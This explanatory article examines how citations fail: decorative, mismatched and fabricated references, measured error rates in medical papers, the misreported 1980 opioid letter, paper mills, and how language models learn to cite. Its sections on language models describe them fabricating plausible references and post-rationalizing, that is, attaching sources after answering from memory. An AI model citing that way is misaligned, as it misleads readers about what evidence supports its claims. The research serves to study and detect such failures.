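# Decorative and mismatched citations in training data, and what language models learn from them

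## What a citation promises and how it can fail

A citation is a mention in one work of another work that bears on what the first one states. The cited work's authors, title, year and place of publication usually appear in a reference list at the end, so that readers can find the work and check it. Authors use citations to support claims, give credit, and show how their research relates to other people's. Many citations fail to serve these purposes. A *decorative citation* makes a text look well sourced but does not support its claims. A *mismatched citation* points to a real work that does not contain what the citing sentence attributes to it. A *fabricated reference* describes a work that does not exist.

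Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of text, which include scholarly papers with good and bad citations. The citations the models write fail in much the same ways as the bad ones in those papers. To ask whether the bad citations in the papers cause the models' failures, it helps to know first what a sound citation does.

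### What citations are for

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1973 that scientists cite mainly to give their peers credit. Social constructivists answered that authors cite to persuade, using references to defend their claims against attack whether or not the cited work influenced them. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies and found both scientific and non-scientific reasons for citing. In one survey they cover, of 50 psychologists and 49 biologists, the most common reasons were general background (37.3%), conceptual ideas (31.0%) and methods or data (13.4%). Purely social references seem to be rare, making up only 20 of 1,410 in a study of 32 French chemists.

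Researchers have proposed dozens of schemes for sorting citations by what they do. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues introduced a widely used one in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016). They labeled 1,969 citations in papers on natural language processing, assigning one of seven functions to each. They also marked each citation as *essential* if a reader needs the cited work to understand the paper's contribution, or as *positioning* if the citation places the paper in a wider context.

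| Function | What the cited work does for the citing paper | Citations | Share essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Gives relevant information about the field | 1,021 | 0% |
| Uses | Supplies data or methods that the paper uses | 365 | 98% |
| Comparison or contrast | Resembles the paper's approach or differs from it | 344 | 23% |
| Motivation | Shows a need for the paper's data, goals or methods | 98 | 7% |
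| Future work | Offers a path for later research | 68 | 0% |
| Continuation | Is earlier work by the same authors, which the paper expands | 51 | 90% |
| Extension | Supplies data or methods that the paper extends | 22 | 95% |

The team searched for extra examples of the rarer functions, so the counts are not exact shares for the field. Still, about half the citations are background, and none of those is essential.

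An older word for many such citations is *perfunctory*. In 1975 the physicists Moravcsik and Murugesan classified the citations in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics, partly by whether each was organic, meaning that the paper needed it, or perfunctory. *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas. The Case of Analytic Philosophy* (2018) reports that they judged 41% perfunctory and concluded that citation counts were a doubtful measure of quality.

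The 41% is best taken as a sign that perfunctory citations are common, not as a precise rate, because competent readers may not agree on what a reference is for. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert raised this objection in 1977, using a footnote by Chubin and Moitra, who had their own scheme for classifying citations. The footnote credits one author with introducing a distinction and adds that Gilbert and a colleague later "reiterated" it. Gilbert argued that under Chubin and Moitra's scheme this could count as perfunctory or as additional information, and that it could also be a veiled rebuke to him for failing to credit the originator. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, gave the same footnote to OpenAI's GPT-5. From the wording alone, the model classed it as supplementary in all 30 runs. When given the full texts, it produced 450 hypotheses about the footnote's purpose, and changes to the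 prompt shifted which readings came up most.

A perfunctory citation is not always a fault. Jurgens and colleagues hold that papers need positioning citations, which link an argument to the line of work it belongs to, as well as essential ones. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (Bao and Teplitskiy, 2023) simulates researchers who choose papers to read by expected quality, discover the actual quality on reading, and cite the ones that influence them. They then fill any remaining slots in their reference lists with papers that suit their narrative, whether or not those papers influenced them. When the simulation included this second, "rhetorical" kind of citing, citation counts tracked quality more closely, the set of cited papers changed more over time, and citations were spread more evenly. Without it, attention stayed on a small elite of papers.

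This simulation is a model, not an observation of real science, and it measures how attention is distributed. It assumes that a rhetorically cited paper supports the author's narrative, so the result justifies citations that an author could have done without, but not citations that misreport their source. Whether a citation misreports its source often depends on the citing sentence. Five references after "several groups have studied this drug" may be perfunctory, but they are honest if the five groups did study it. If the same five follow "this drug prevents strokes", they need to contain evidence about strokes.

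### Three tests

Three questions separate the ways in which a citation can go wrong.

*Does the work exist?* A reader or a program can usually settle this by looking up the reference, but some references are only partly real. Ansari examined 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 66% were entirely invented, 27% had some corrupted details, and 4% carried an identifier that belonged to something else.

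*Citation support* is whether the cited work supports the claim, which much of the literature calls citation correctness. Checking it requires reading the source. Support is different from truth, since a true sentence can cite a work that doesn't support it.

*Did the writer or model use the work in producing the claim?* When a model does, its citation is said to have *citation faithfulness*. Reading the citing text and the source is not enough to answer this question, because the answer depends on how the writer or model produced the claim.

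A citation can lead to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports a case from an audit of AI agents that search medical databases before they answer. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and attached an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The identifier led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine, although the 91% was roughly right and the model had named the correct trial in its prose.

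Across the audit, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations led to no paper. Of the rest, an AI judge found that 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. A judge from a different model family put this at 10.6%, so the exact rate is uncertain. On either figure, a program that checked only whether the cited paper existed would have missed most of the bad citations. In AI-written mathematics, by contrast, almost 54% of references were fabricated, according to work by Son and colleagues that Jeong cites. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) therefore treats checking that a paper exists and checking that it supports the claim as independent, and adds that strong models find it hard to judge support.

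### One sentence, four references

Suppose a review article contains the sentence "Torvadine lowers the risk of stroke in adults with high blood pressure", followed by four references. The drug and the references are invented.

Reference A reports a large randomized trial in such adults, with clearly fewer strokes among those who took torvadine. Reference B reports another trial of torvadine in the same kind of patient, but that trial measured blood pressure and did not count strokes. Reference C is a paper on a fungal disease of wheat. Reference D has a plausible title, three surnames familiar from stroke research and the name of a real journal, but the article does not exist.

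| Reference | Does it exist? | Does it support the sentence? | Did the writer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the stroke trial | Yes | Yes | Unknown from the text |
| B, the blood-pressure trial | Yes | No | Possibly |
| C, the wheat paper | Yes | No | Almost certainly not |
| D, the invented article | No | No | No |

B is probably the mismatch a busy reader would miss, because it has the right drug, the right patients and a favorable result. The writer may well have read it and reasoned that lower blood pressure should mean fewer strokes. That is a sensible guess, but it is not one of the trial's findings, so B is mismatched even though the writer may have used it. C is also mismatched, perhaps because someone miscopied an identifier, and anyone who opens it will see the problem at once.

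D looks sound, but a search finds no paper that matches it. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes similar references produced by language models. They combine real surnames from the field that never appeared together on a paper, and they name respected journals or conferences that never published the title. Some of the titles closely resemble those of real papers.

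A supports the claim, so the sentence would pass a check for whether its claim has any backing. But a reader who sees four references will probably think the claim is better established than one trial can make it, and that extra confidence depends on B, C and D.

A itself may still fail the test of use. One writer might read the trial report and then write the sentence. Another, who has believed for years that torvadine prevents strokes, might write the same sentence from memory, search for a paper that agrees, and find A. The printed result is the same, but the second writer has engaged in *post-rationalization*, which means writing the claim first and then attaching a source that looks as if it fits.

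Even though A supports the sentence, the citation can mislead readers. Most readers do not open most references, and they take a citation as a sign that the evidence shaped the claim. The second writer would have made the same claim if A had found no benefit, and would have kept looking for a trial that found one. This may matter little to a reader who opens A and understands it, but over many sentences, this way of working produces a text in which every citation supports its sentence and the contrary evidence is missing.

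### How a language model comes to cite

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A surname or a year in a reference takes up one token or a few. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model works through a large body of text, the *training corpus*, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behavior, so as to reduce the loss

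L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. The loss is low when these probabilities are high. No term in it depends on whether a reference exists or supports the sentence before it, so those facts can affect training only where they make the next token easier to predict.

In *post-training*, developers train the model further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards from an automatic score. This training shapes how the model responds to requests, including whether it gives sources and in what form.

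A trained model that has only its parameters to draw on must cite from memory, building the reference token by token. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that models fabricate references by combining names, venues and technical terms that are highly probable for a field, and that the results look authentic because references follow a rigid format. Models can cite some papers correctly from memory. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Niimi that models reproduce a paper's reference more accurately the more often other papers cite it, presumably because famous papers appear many times in the corpus. It also reports fabrication rates from 18% to 95% in earlier studies, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked. Some of those studies date from 2023, so the highest rates are weak evidence about current models.

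The other situation is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search system fetches documents and places them in the model's input, and the model answers from them and cites them. This removes much of the reason to invent references, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* still found that models made up 3–13% of their web addresses when given real search results. A model can also cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. *FACTUM* (2026) gives the example of a model that states a correct fact from one document but credits it to another, which contains conflicting information.

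A model that retrieves documents can still answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees, which is called post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document in the input states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that cites the first document may have taken the answer from it, or may have answered from memory and added the citation afterwards. The output is the same either way, but the citation is faithful only in the first case, because the paper's definition requires the document to support the statement and to have causally affected it. If the model instead cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the cited document doesn't support the answer either.

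Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citing and answering can be separate processes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) traced which components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, affected whether it added a citation mark. That choice depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, and it seemed to happen alongside answering instead of following from the answer. The study used short questions with one-fact answers, and larger models may work differently.

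Bad citations in a model's output are therefore hard to trace to a cause. If *GhostCite* is right about the mechanism, a model could learn to fabricate references even from a corpus in which every reference was sound, because their regular format is enough. A corpus full of references like B and C might make bad citations more common by teaching the model that a reference only has to look as if it belongs. It might also make no difference, if the model cannot tell such references from good ones or if post-training overrides the habit.

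## How honest papers come to cite sources that do not support them

Real papers contain many references like B, the blood-pressure trial attached to a claim about strokes. Researchers who study citations call a sentence that misreports its source a *quotation error*, even if it quotes nothing word for word. They have counted such errors since the 1980s, mostly in medicine. Nearly all the papers they checked came out before chatbots could write papers, so people made nearly all of these errors, and most can be explained without bad intent.

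### Counting the errors

Checking whether sources support the claims they are cited for is simple but slow. A reader gets the source and judges whether it contains what the citing sentence attributes to it. Most studies grade the errors they find. In a *major* error, the source contradicts the claim, fails to support it or is unrelated to it. In a *minor* error, a detail is wrong but the claim still broadly holds. De Lacey and colleagues gave examples of both in 1985, in what was probably the first such study. In one major error, a paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. In one minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

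*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 medical studies, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) added 18 more.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| Items checked | 7,321 references | 32,074 quotations |
| Citations with any error | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Citations with a major error | 11.9% | 8.0% |
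| Spread between studies, any error | 6.7–83.0% (lowest to highest) | 5–46% (prediction interval) |
| Spread between studies, major errors | 2.2–55.0% (lowest to highest) | 2–26% (prediction interval) |

The drop in the table comes from a change in how the error rate is calculated. A paper cites each of its references 1.56 times on average. If a study finds errors in 20 of 100 references, the rate per reference is 20%, but those references probably correspond to about 156 citing sentences, so the rate per citing sentence is about 13%. In 2025 Baethge and Jergas used citing sentences as the denominator and estimated their number for the 22 studies that had not reported it. When they recalculated the 28 older studies in the same way, they got 17.0%, almost exactly the new figure. They also found no trend over time.

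The new figure may be too low. The total error rate was 21.5% in the 24 studies whose denominators did not have to be estimated, compared with 12.7% in the other 22. If readers in those 22 studies checked only one citing sentence per reference, the estimated denominators include sentences that nobody checked, which would lower the error rate. Baethge and Jergas think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

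The spread matters more than the average, because a 95% prediction interval of 2–26% for major errors means that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find one major error in fifty citations or one in four. Some of this variation reflects real differences between journals and topics, and some reflects differences in how readers judge the citations. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree, averaged a respectable 0.73 in the seven studies in the 2025 review that reported it. But in the one study that Jergas and Baethge found with separate figures for major and minor errors, it was only 0.26 for minor errors. The rate of major errors, roughly one citation in twelve with a wide margin, is therefore the safer number to use.

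Journals with higher impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles, had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The errors often involve claims that matter to the citing paper. In a 2020 study of psychiatric papers, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% to be of intermediate importance, and 5% to be negligible.

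There is less evidence from outside medicine, but it points the same way. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two recent counts. Cobb and colleagues checked 3,347 citations in eight leading psychology journals and found 81.2% accurate. Smith and colleagues checked 250 citations in high-profile science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and found errors in 25%. Jergas and Baethge describe an ecology study of 306 references, in which 7.2% did not support the statement they were cited for, 11.1% were ambiguous, and 5.6% pointed to a secondary source. They also list studies in marine biology, geography and veterinary medicine with similar results. They knew of no study that compared medicine with the humanities, where footnotes give authors room to explain what a source contributes and might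 make a misleading citation harder to get away with.

### How the errors arise

Many mismatched citations in honest papers have ordinary causes. An author misreads a source, or remembers it as more favorable than it is, or moves a sentence during revision and leaves its reference behind. Baethge and Jergas write, from their own experience of writing, reviewing and editing, that such slips happen easily, particularly under time pressure. Authors also add references to please a colleague or a reviewer, and there is no sharp line between this and the deliberate manipulation that paper mills and citation sellers practice.

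Citing a paper after reading only its abstract may be another cause. An abstract leaves out most of a study's conditions and may present a disappointing result too favorably, so someone who reads no further can misreport the study in good faith. Baethge and Jergas advise against the practice, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors it causes. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It found that researchers report a paper's findings more faithfully when its full text is free to read, when it is recent, when it is in their own field, and when they wrote it themselves. These results fit the idea that people misreport what they have not read closely, but the study compared texts and did not observe anyone reading.

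Authors also cite a review for a finding that belongs to one of the studies it covers. Researchers call this a *secondary quotation* and disagree on whether it is an error. The review may report the finding correctly, and a good review can serve a reader better than a single study. But a reader who follows the reference does not find the data, the original researchers get no credit, and any mistake in the review passes into the new paper. Across 18 studies, 5.3% of quotations were secondary. When Jergas and Baethge excluded them, as far as the studies allowed, their 2015 total error rate fell from 25.4% to 21.5%, so secondary quotations are only a small part of the problem.

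If authors take their account of a study from a later paper, errors should build up along the chain. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 13 million pairs of sentences. Their program picked out sentences that report a finding and end in a single citation, then searched the cited paper's results and conclusions for the closest match. A trained model scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims), and the best match's score was used as the citation's fidelity. Most scores were around 3.5. Fidelity was lower when authors cited both an original paper and an intermediary that also cites it, and lower still when the intermediary had itself reported the original loosely. Chen and colleagues call this the telephone effect. The study is quasi-experimental because nobody assigned authors to use an intermediary, and authors who use one may also be less careful in other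 ways. The scores also don't show how many citations are wrong, since a loose but fair paraphrase and a false report can both score 3.

### What repeated misprints reveal

Authors can copy a reference without opening the work. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated how often this happens by studying misprints in citations of a physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. But there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. People who mistype a number independently rarely produce the same wrong number, so the repeats must come mostly from copying.

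Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006), give a derivation that needs almost no mathematics. Each of the 45 misprints began with one slip. The other 151 are copies, or about 3.4 for every slip. Someone who copies a reference cannot tell a wrong page number from a right one, so correct references should spread at the same rate. For every reference that an author took from the original paper, then, there are about 3.4 copies. With D different misprints and T misprints in total, the share R of citers who went to the original is

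R ≈ 1 / (1 + (T − D)/D) = D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

Copiers make slips of their own, so the full model is a little more complicated. Each new citer finds the reference in a paper that already cites the work. With probability R the citer takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the paper at hand. Either way, the citer introduces a new misprint with probability M. With N citations in all, this gives

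R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22

A further correction, which starts the process from a single correct reference, lowers the result to 0.17. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the exercise for twelve famous physics papers. If R is the same for all of them, its most likely value is about 0.2. They concluded that authors copy 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

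Even a misprint with a probability of 1 in 50 should appear by chance only about 4 times among 196 misprints, but one appeared 78 times. This counters the objection that some misprints are more likely than others, so two authors might make the same one independently. Critics also pointed out that authors repeat their own earlier misprints, and correcting for this raises the crude estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database adds errors as well. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 supposed misprints in the citing papers and found that 16 were correct there. These problems make the exact percentage doubtful, but they don't overturn the finding that copying is common.

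The inference that people who copy a citation have not read the paper is weaker. The 2003 paper reported that only about 20% of citers read the original, but it counted as a reader anyone who had consulted the original or another trusted source, such as a well-kept database. By that definition, someone who downloads a database record and never opens the paper is a reader, while someone who studies the paper closely but pastes the reference from a colleague's list is not. In their later papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot prove that copiers had not read the work.

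The estimate also comes from famous papers, because only those collect enough misprints to analyze, and physicists may know what these papers say from textbooks. Other studies found different rates of copying. *Theory of citing* (2011), also by Simkin and Roychowdhury, reports that Broadus examined 148 papers citing both a well-known book and a work whose title the book had misprinted. Only 34 of them, or 23%, repeated the misprint. In a much smaller study, Hoerman and Nowicke looked at seven papers that quoted a passage an earlier work had garbled, and six had apparently copied the passage from that work.

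Authors who copy a reference and its description from another paper, without checking the source, lose the chance to notice a quotation error. Copying does not by itself produce the error, since a correct description stays correct when it is copied.

### A letter about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction, one of them major. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients without such a history, "despite widespread use of narcotic drugs in hospitals".

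The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months or years. David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were so limited that they might also have missed cases, including any that came to light after discharge. But the title mentions neither hospitals nor the patients' histories, and an author who knew only the title would have written the same sentence that many later wrote. Until the journal put its archive online in 2010, anyone who wanted to read past the title had to find the printed issue.

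Leung, Macdonald, Juurlink and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged how each one presented it. Of the citing articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. At least 322 articles, more than half, must therefore have done both. Eleven other letters that the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

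Not all of the 439 citations are major errors. It is fair to cite the letter for the claim that addiction is rare among patients given opioids in hospital. But some authors went much further. According to CBS News, one wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Citations of the letter rose considerably after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. By the 2010s, far fewer authors were citing the letter with approval.

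Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. They note that prescription opioids killed more than 183,000 people in the United States between 1999 and 2015. Their count of what authors wrote cannot establish how many doctors prescribed differently as a result, and the citations were not the only source of reassurance. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the drug's addiction risk. The misreported letter probably made the company's message easier to believe, but nobody can say by how much.

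### How a hypothesis became a fact

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one claim through many papers, whereas the 608 citations all point to one letter. Many specialists believed that muscle fibers in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this belief, along with the 675 citations among them. He sorted the papers by whether they contained relevant experimental data, and the citations by whether they supported the belief. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

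Of the ten most important papers with data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported largely the same results. In three of the six critical papers, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They saw no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibers. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, roughly 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so hostility to rival laboratories does not explain the difference.

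Greenberg found that some authors did cite contrary results but reversed their meaning, which he calls *citation diversion*. One group had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few fibers containing either in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation.

Other papers cited a guess as a finding. A paper from the original laboratory had suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. The order matters because a cause must come before its effect. In all, 27 papers presented this order as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and they gave 37 citations for it. Nine of those citations were to papers that contained nothing about the order of events.

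Review articles did much to spread the belief. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Greenberg also counted *citation paths*, the chains of citations that connect one paper to another through papers in between. Of about 220,000 supportive paths, 95% ran through four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data. This concentration is more significant than the number of paths, since possible paths multiply quickly as any network grows. Greenberg then tested whether neglect of the contrary papers was enough to produce the imbalance by simulating a network in which every author who cited supportive data also cited the equivalent critical data available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

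Greenberg chose this claim because it mattered to patients and many specialists accepted it, so the case does not show how often such things happen. It does show how much an error rate can miss. A reader who compares sentences with sources would catch the reversed results and the promoted hypothesis, but would pass nearly every citation to the four supportive papers, because those papers do contain what the citing authors attributed to them. The comparison would not reveal the six papers that most authors left out.

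### Checking citations by machine

Over forty years, researchers have checked about 32,000 citations in medicine by hand. A language model could check that many quickly. Huang and colleagues tested how well models do this. They gave each model a citing sentence and the cited paper's abstract, sometimes with extracts from the full text. The model had to decide whether the source supported the sentence, contradicted it or did not contain enough information to tell. They scored each of these three verdicts by F1, which combines how often the model was right when it gave that verdict with the share of true cases it found, and then averaged the three scores. A perfect score is 100.

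They used two sets of examples. One is SciFact, in which annotators reduced citing sentences to single claims and checked them against abstracts. The other is 222 real citations from Smith and colleagues' study of high-profile journals.

| Method | SciFact claims | Real citations |
|---|---|---|
| Best large model with instructions only | 85 | 38 |
| Best with retrieved passages added | 68 | 43 |
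| Best large model after training on the task | 87 | 51 |
| SciBERT, a much smaller and older model, after training | 74 | 53 |

On real citations, no method reached an F1 of 30 for the most important verdict, "contradicts", which here included sources that only partly supported the sentence. The methods often mistook a shared topic for support. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, judged 87% of one set of SciFact examples to be supported. It accepted a claim that vitamin B12 deficiency lowers homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, although the abstract never mentions the vitamin. It would probably also have accepted Reference B, which has the right drug but the wrong outcome.

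These scores understate what machines can do now, because the models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier and the best current ones are far stronger. The test was also harsh. Huang and colleagues merged "partially substantiated" with "unsubstantiated", so the models had to catch small inaccuracies that human readers often disagree about too, and there were only 222 examples to learn from. Still, better models have not solved the problem. In Jeong's audit of medical AI agents, one AI judge found about 50% more unsupported citations than the other.

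An editor who checks flagged citations by hand can tolerate many false alarms, but they distort an estimate of how common errors are. Most citations are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 citations contain a major error, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 720 real errors and 920 sound citations, for an apparent error rate of 16.4%, about twice the true 8%. A researcher who knows both of the detector's rates can correct the estimate: (16.4 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.08. But people have to measure those rates by reading a sample of the same literature, since a detector that scores 87 on tidy claims can score 51 on real citations.

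## Paper mills, predatory journals and bought citations

Some references are added to fill out a paper written for sale, or because somebody paid for a citation or had the power to demand one. Unlike a reference to a blood-pressure trial that the author misremembers, these were never meant to support the sentence that cites them. They produce a *padded reference list*, one that contains irrelevant or unneeded works added for looks or to raise citation counts. Researchers benefit from padding because universities and funders judge them partly by how many papers they publish and how often others cite them.

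### From template to journal

A *paper mill* is a business that makes and sells research papers, places in their author lists, or citations. Many of its customers are early in their careers. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, mention doctoral students who cannot graduate without a publication, hospital doctors who need one for promotion, and researchers who want a stronger record before applying for a grant.

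A mill can produce many manuscripts cheaply from a template. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* explains that many human genes remain unstudied, so a mill can take a genuine paper about one gene, substitute another, and often keep the same figures and tables. The substitution can introduce errors in the nucleotide sequences, the strings of genetic letters that specify which gene an experiment targets. Jennifer Byrne and Cyril Labbé searched 12,000 papers on human genes and found 700 with wrong sequences. Honest laboratories make this mistake too, so a wrong sequence is a reason to suspect a paper but doesn't prove that a mill produced it.

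Next, the mill sells places on the author list. *BuyTheBy* (2026) is a dataset of 18,710 mill advertisements with 51,812 prices. Each extra name brings in more money for the same manuscript, and papers from one Russian mill had 3.9 authors on average, against 2.6 in the discipline as a whole. Some mills also add a well-known scientist without the scientist's knowledge, because a famous name makes an editor less likely to reject the paper at once, according to ISMPP (2026), a society for medical publication professionals. Porter and McIntosh note that a dishonest lead author can also sell places on a genuine study without telling the colleagues who did the work.

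To get the paper into a journal, a mill may send it to several at once and wait for one to accept, or it may find help inside one. Many journals invite outside academics to edit special issues, and some of these guest editors have let in weak papers by acquaintances and arranged friendly reviews. Mills also invent reviewers. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) adds that people working for mills may impersonate well-known scholars to get onto editorial boards.

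Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, found signs of inside help at *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They tested whether each of its 18,329 editors had accepted more later-retracted papers than chance would explain. Because so many tests would flag some editors by chance, the team set a threshold at which only about 5% of those flagged should be false alarms, and flagged 22 editors. They then added people with related patterns, such as editors who handled one another's papers unusually often, which brought the group to 45. These 45 made up 0.25% of the editors and handled 1.3% of the journal's papers, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some of that concentration follows from how the team chose them, but 25 of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

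Other mills go through a broker. Richardson and colleagues followed a company called ARDA, whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a major index of journals, dropped a group of them, ARDA replaced them with others on its site. Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. Some of the listed journals published articles unrelated to their subject, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV care. In the five journals that the team inspected closely, between 34% and 98.7% of articles fell outside the journal's stated subject.

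### What the references in a mill paper are for

A mill paper needs references simply to look like a paper. Whamond, Barnett and Byrne, in *Analysis of Cancer Research Discussion Text and References*, compared 22 retracted mill papers from leading cancer journals with 100 other papers, half of them from the same journals. The mill papers had a median of 42 references, compared with 47 and 51 in the two comparison groups. But a larger share of the mill papers' references first appeared in the discussion section, which normally interprets the results. More of the sentences in that section gave background and cited a source for the first time. Whamond and colleagues call these references possibly superfluous. The sample is small, and the comparison did not test whether the references supported the sentences that cited them.

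Templates could also produce mismatched citations directly. If a mill changes the gene named in a sentence but keeps the reference, the sentence cites a study of a different gene. The topic, disease and method would still look right.

Paper mills include some references because citations are part of what they sell. A mill can add one customer's paper to the next customer's reference list at almost no cost. Porter and McIntosh expect mill papers to depend on such citations, because other scientists have little reason to cite poor or repetitive work.

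The best direct evidence comes from *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Guerra-Tort and colleagues, 2024), which examined 416 mill papers that journals retracted in 2022, along with 14,411 of their references and 8,479 citations to them. About 42% of the papers had links to other retracted papers, mostly from mills, and some formed clusters of around 50 that cited one another. But only 473 of the nearly 23,000 references and citations, about 2%, involved papers retracted for coming from mills. The true share is probably higher, because many mill papers remain undetected. Still, most of what these papers cited looks like ordinary science. They gained respectability by citing mainstream research, which mostly did not cite them back. Almost half of their references were to journals in the top quarter of their field, and 29% were to papers led from the United States,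 whereas only 5% of the papers that cited them were led from there.

Much of a paper mill's reference list consists of real works that look relevant, with some paid citations mixed in. Counting links between papers cannot show how many of the cited works support the sentences they are attached to.

### How many mill papers there are

Richardson and colleagues based their count on experts' lists of suspects. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) used a program to screen a whole field. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked on that screening, then led a study of citations in cancer journals, published in *PNAS* in October 2026.

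| Study | What it counted | Suspected papers | How it dealt with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues | Papers on experts' lists of suspected mill products | 32,786 | Relied on the experts' judgment |
| Scancar and colleagues | Cancer papers from 1999–2024 whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted mill papers | 261,245 of 2,647,471 (9.87%) | Measured the program's errors on papers it had not seen |
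| Barnett's citation study | Papers from 2012–2023 in 20 leading molecular cancer journals, flagged by a program of the same kind | 4,085 of 33,159 (12.3%) | Accepted that some flags are wrong and compared large groups |

The figure of 32,786 counts suspected mill papers that experts have noticed. It is not an estimate of how common mill papers are, because nobody drew a sample and unnoticed papers are missing. Thomas Stoeger, one of the study's leaders, told *Horizons*, a Swiss research magazine, that the number of suspected papers has doubled every 18 months. Some of that growth may come from more people looking. Stoeger also said that suspected papers far outnumber those that journals have retracted or that critics have reported on sites such as PubPeer, where readers comment on published work.

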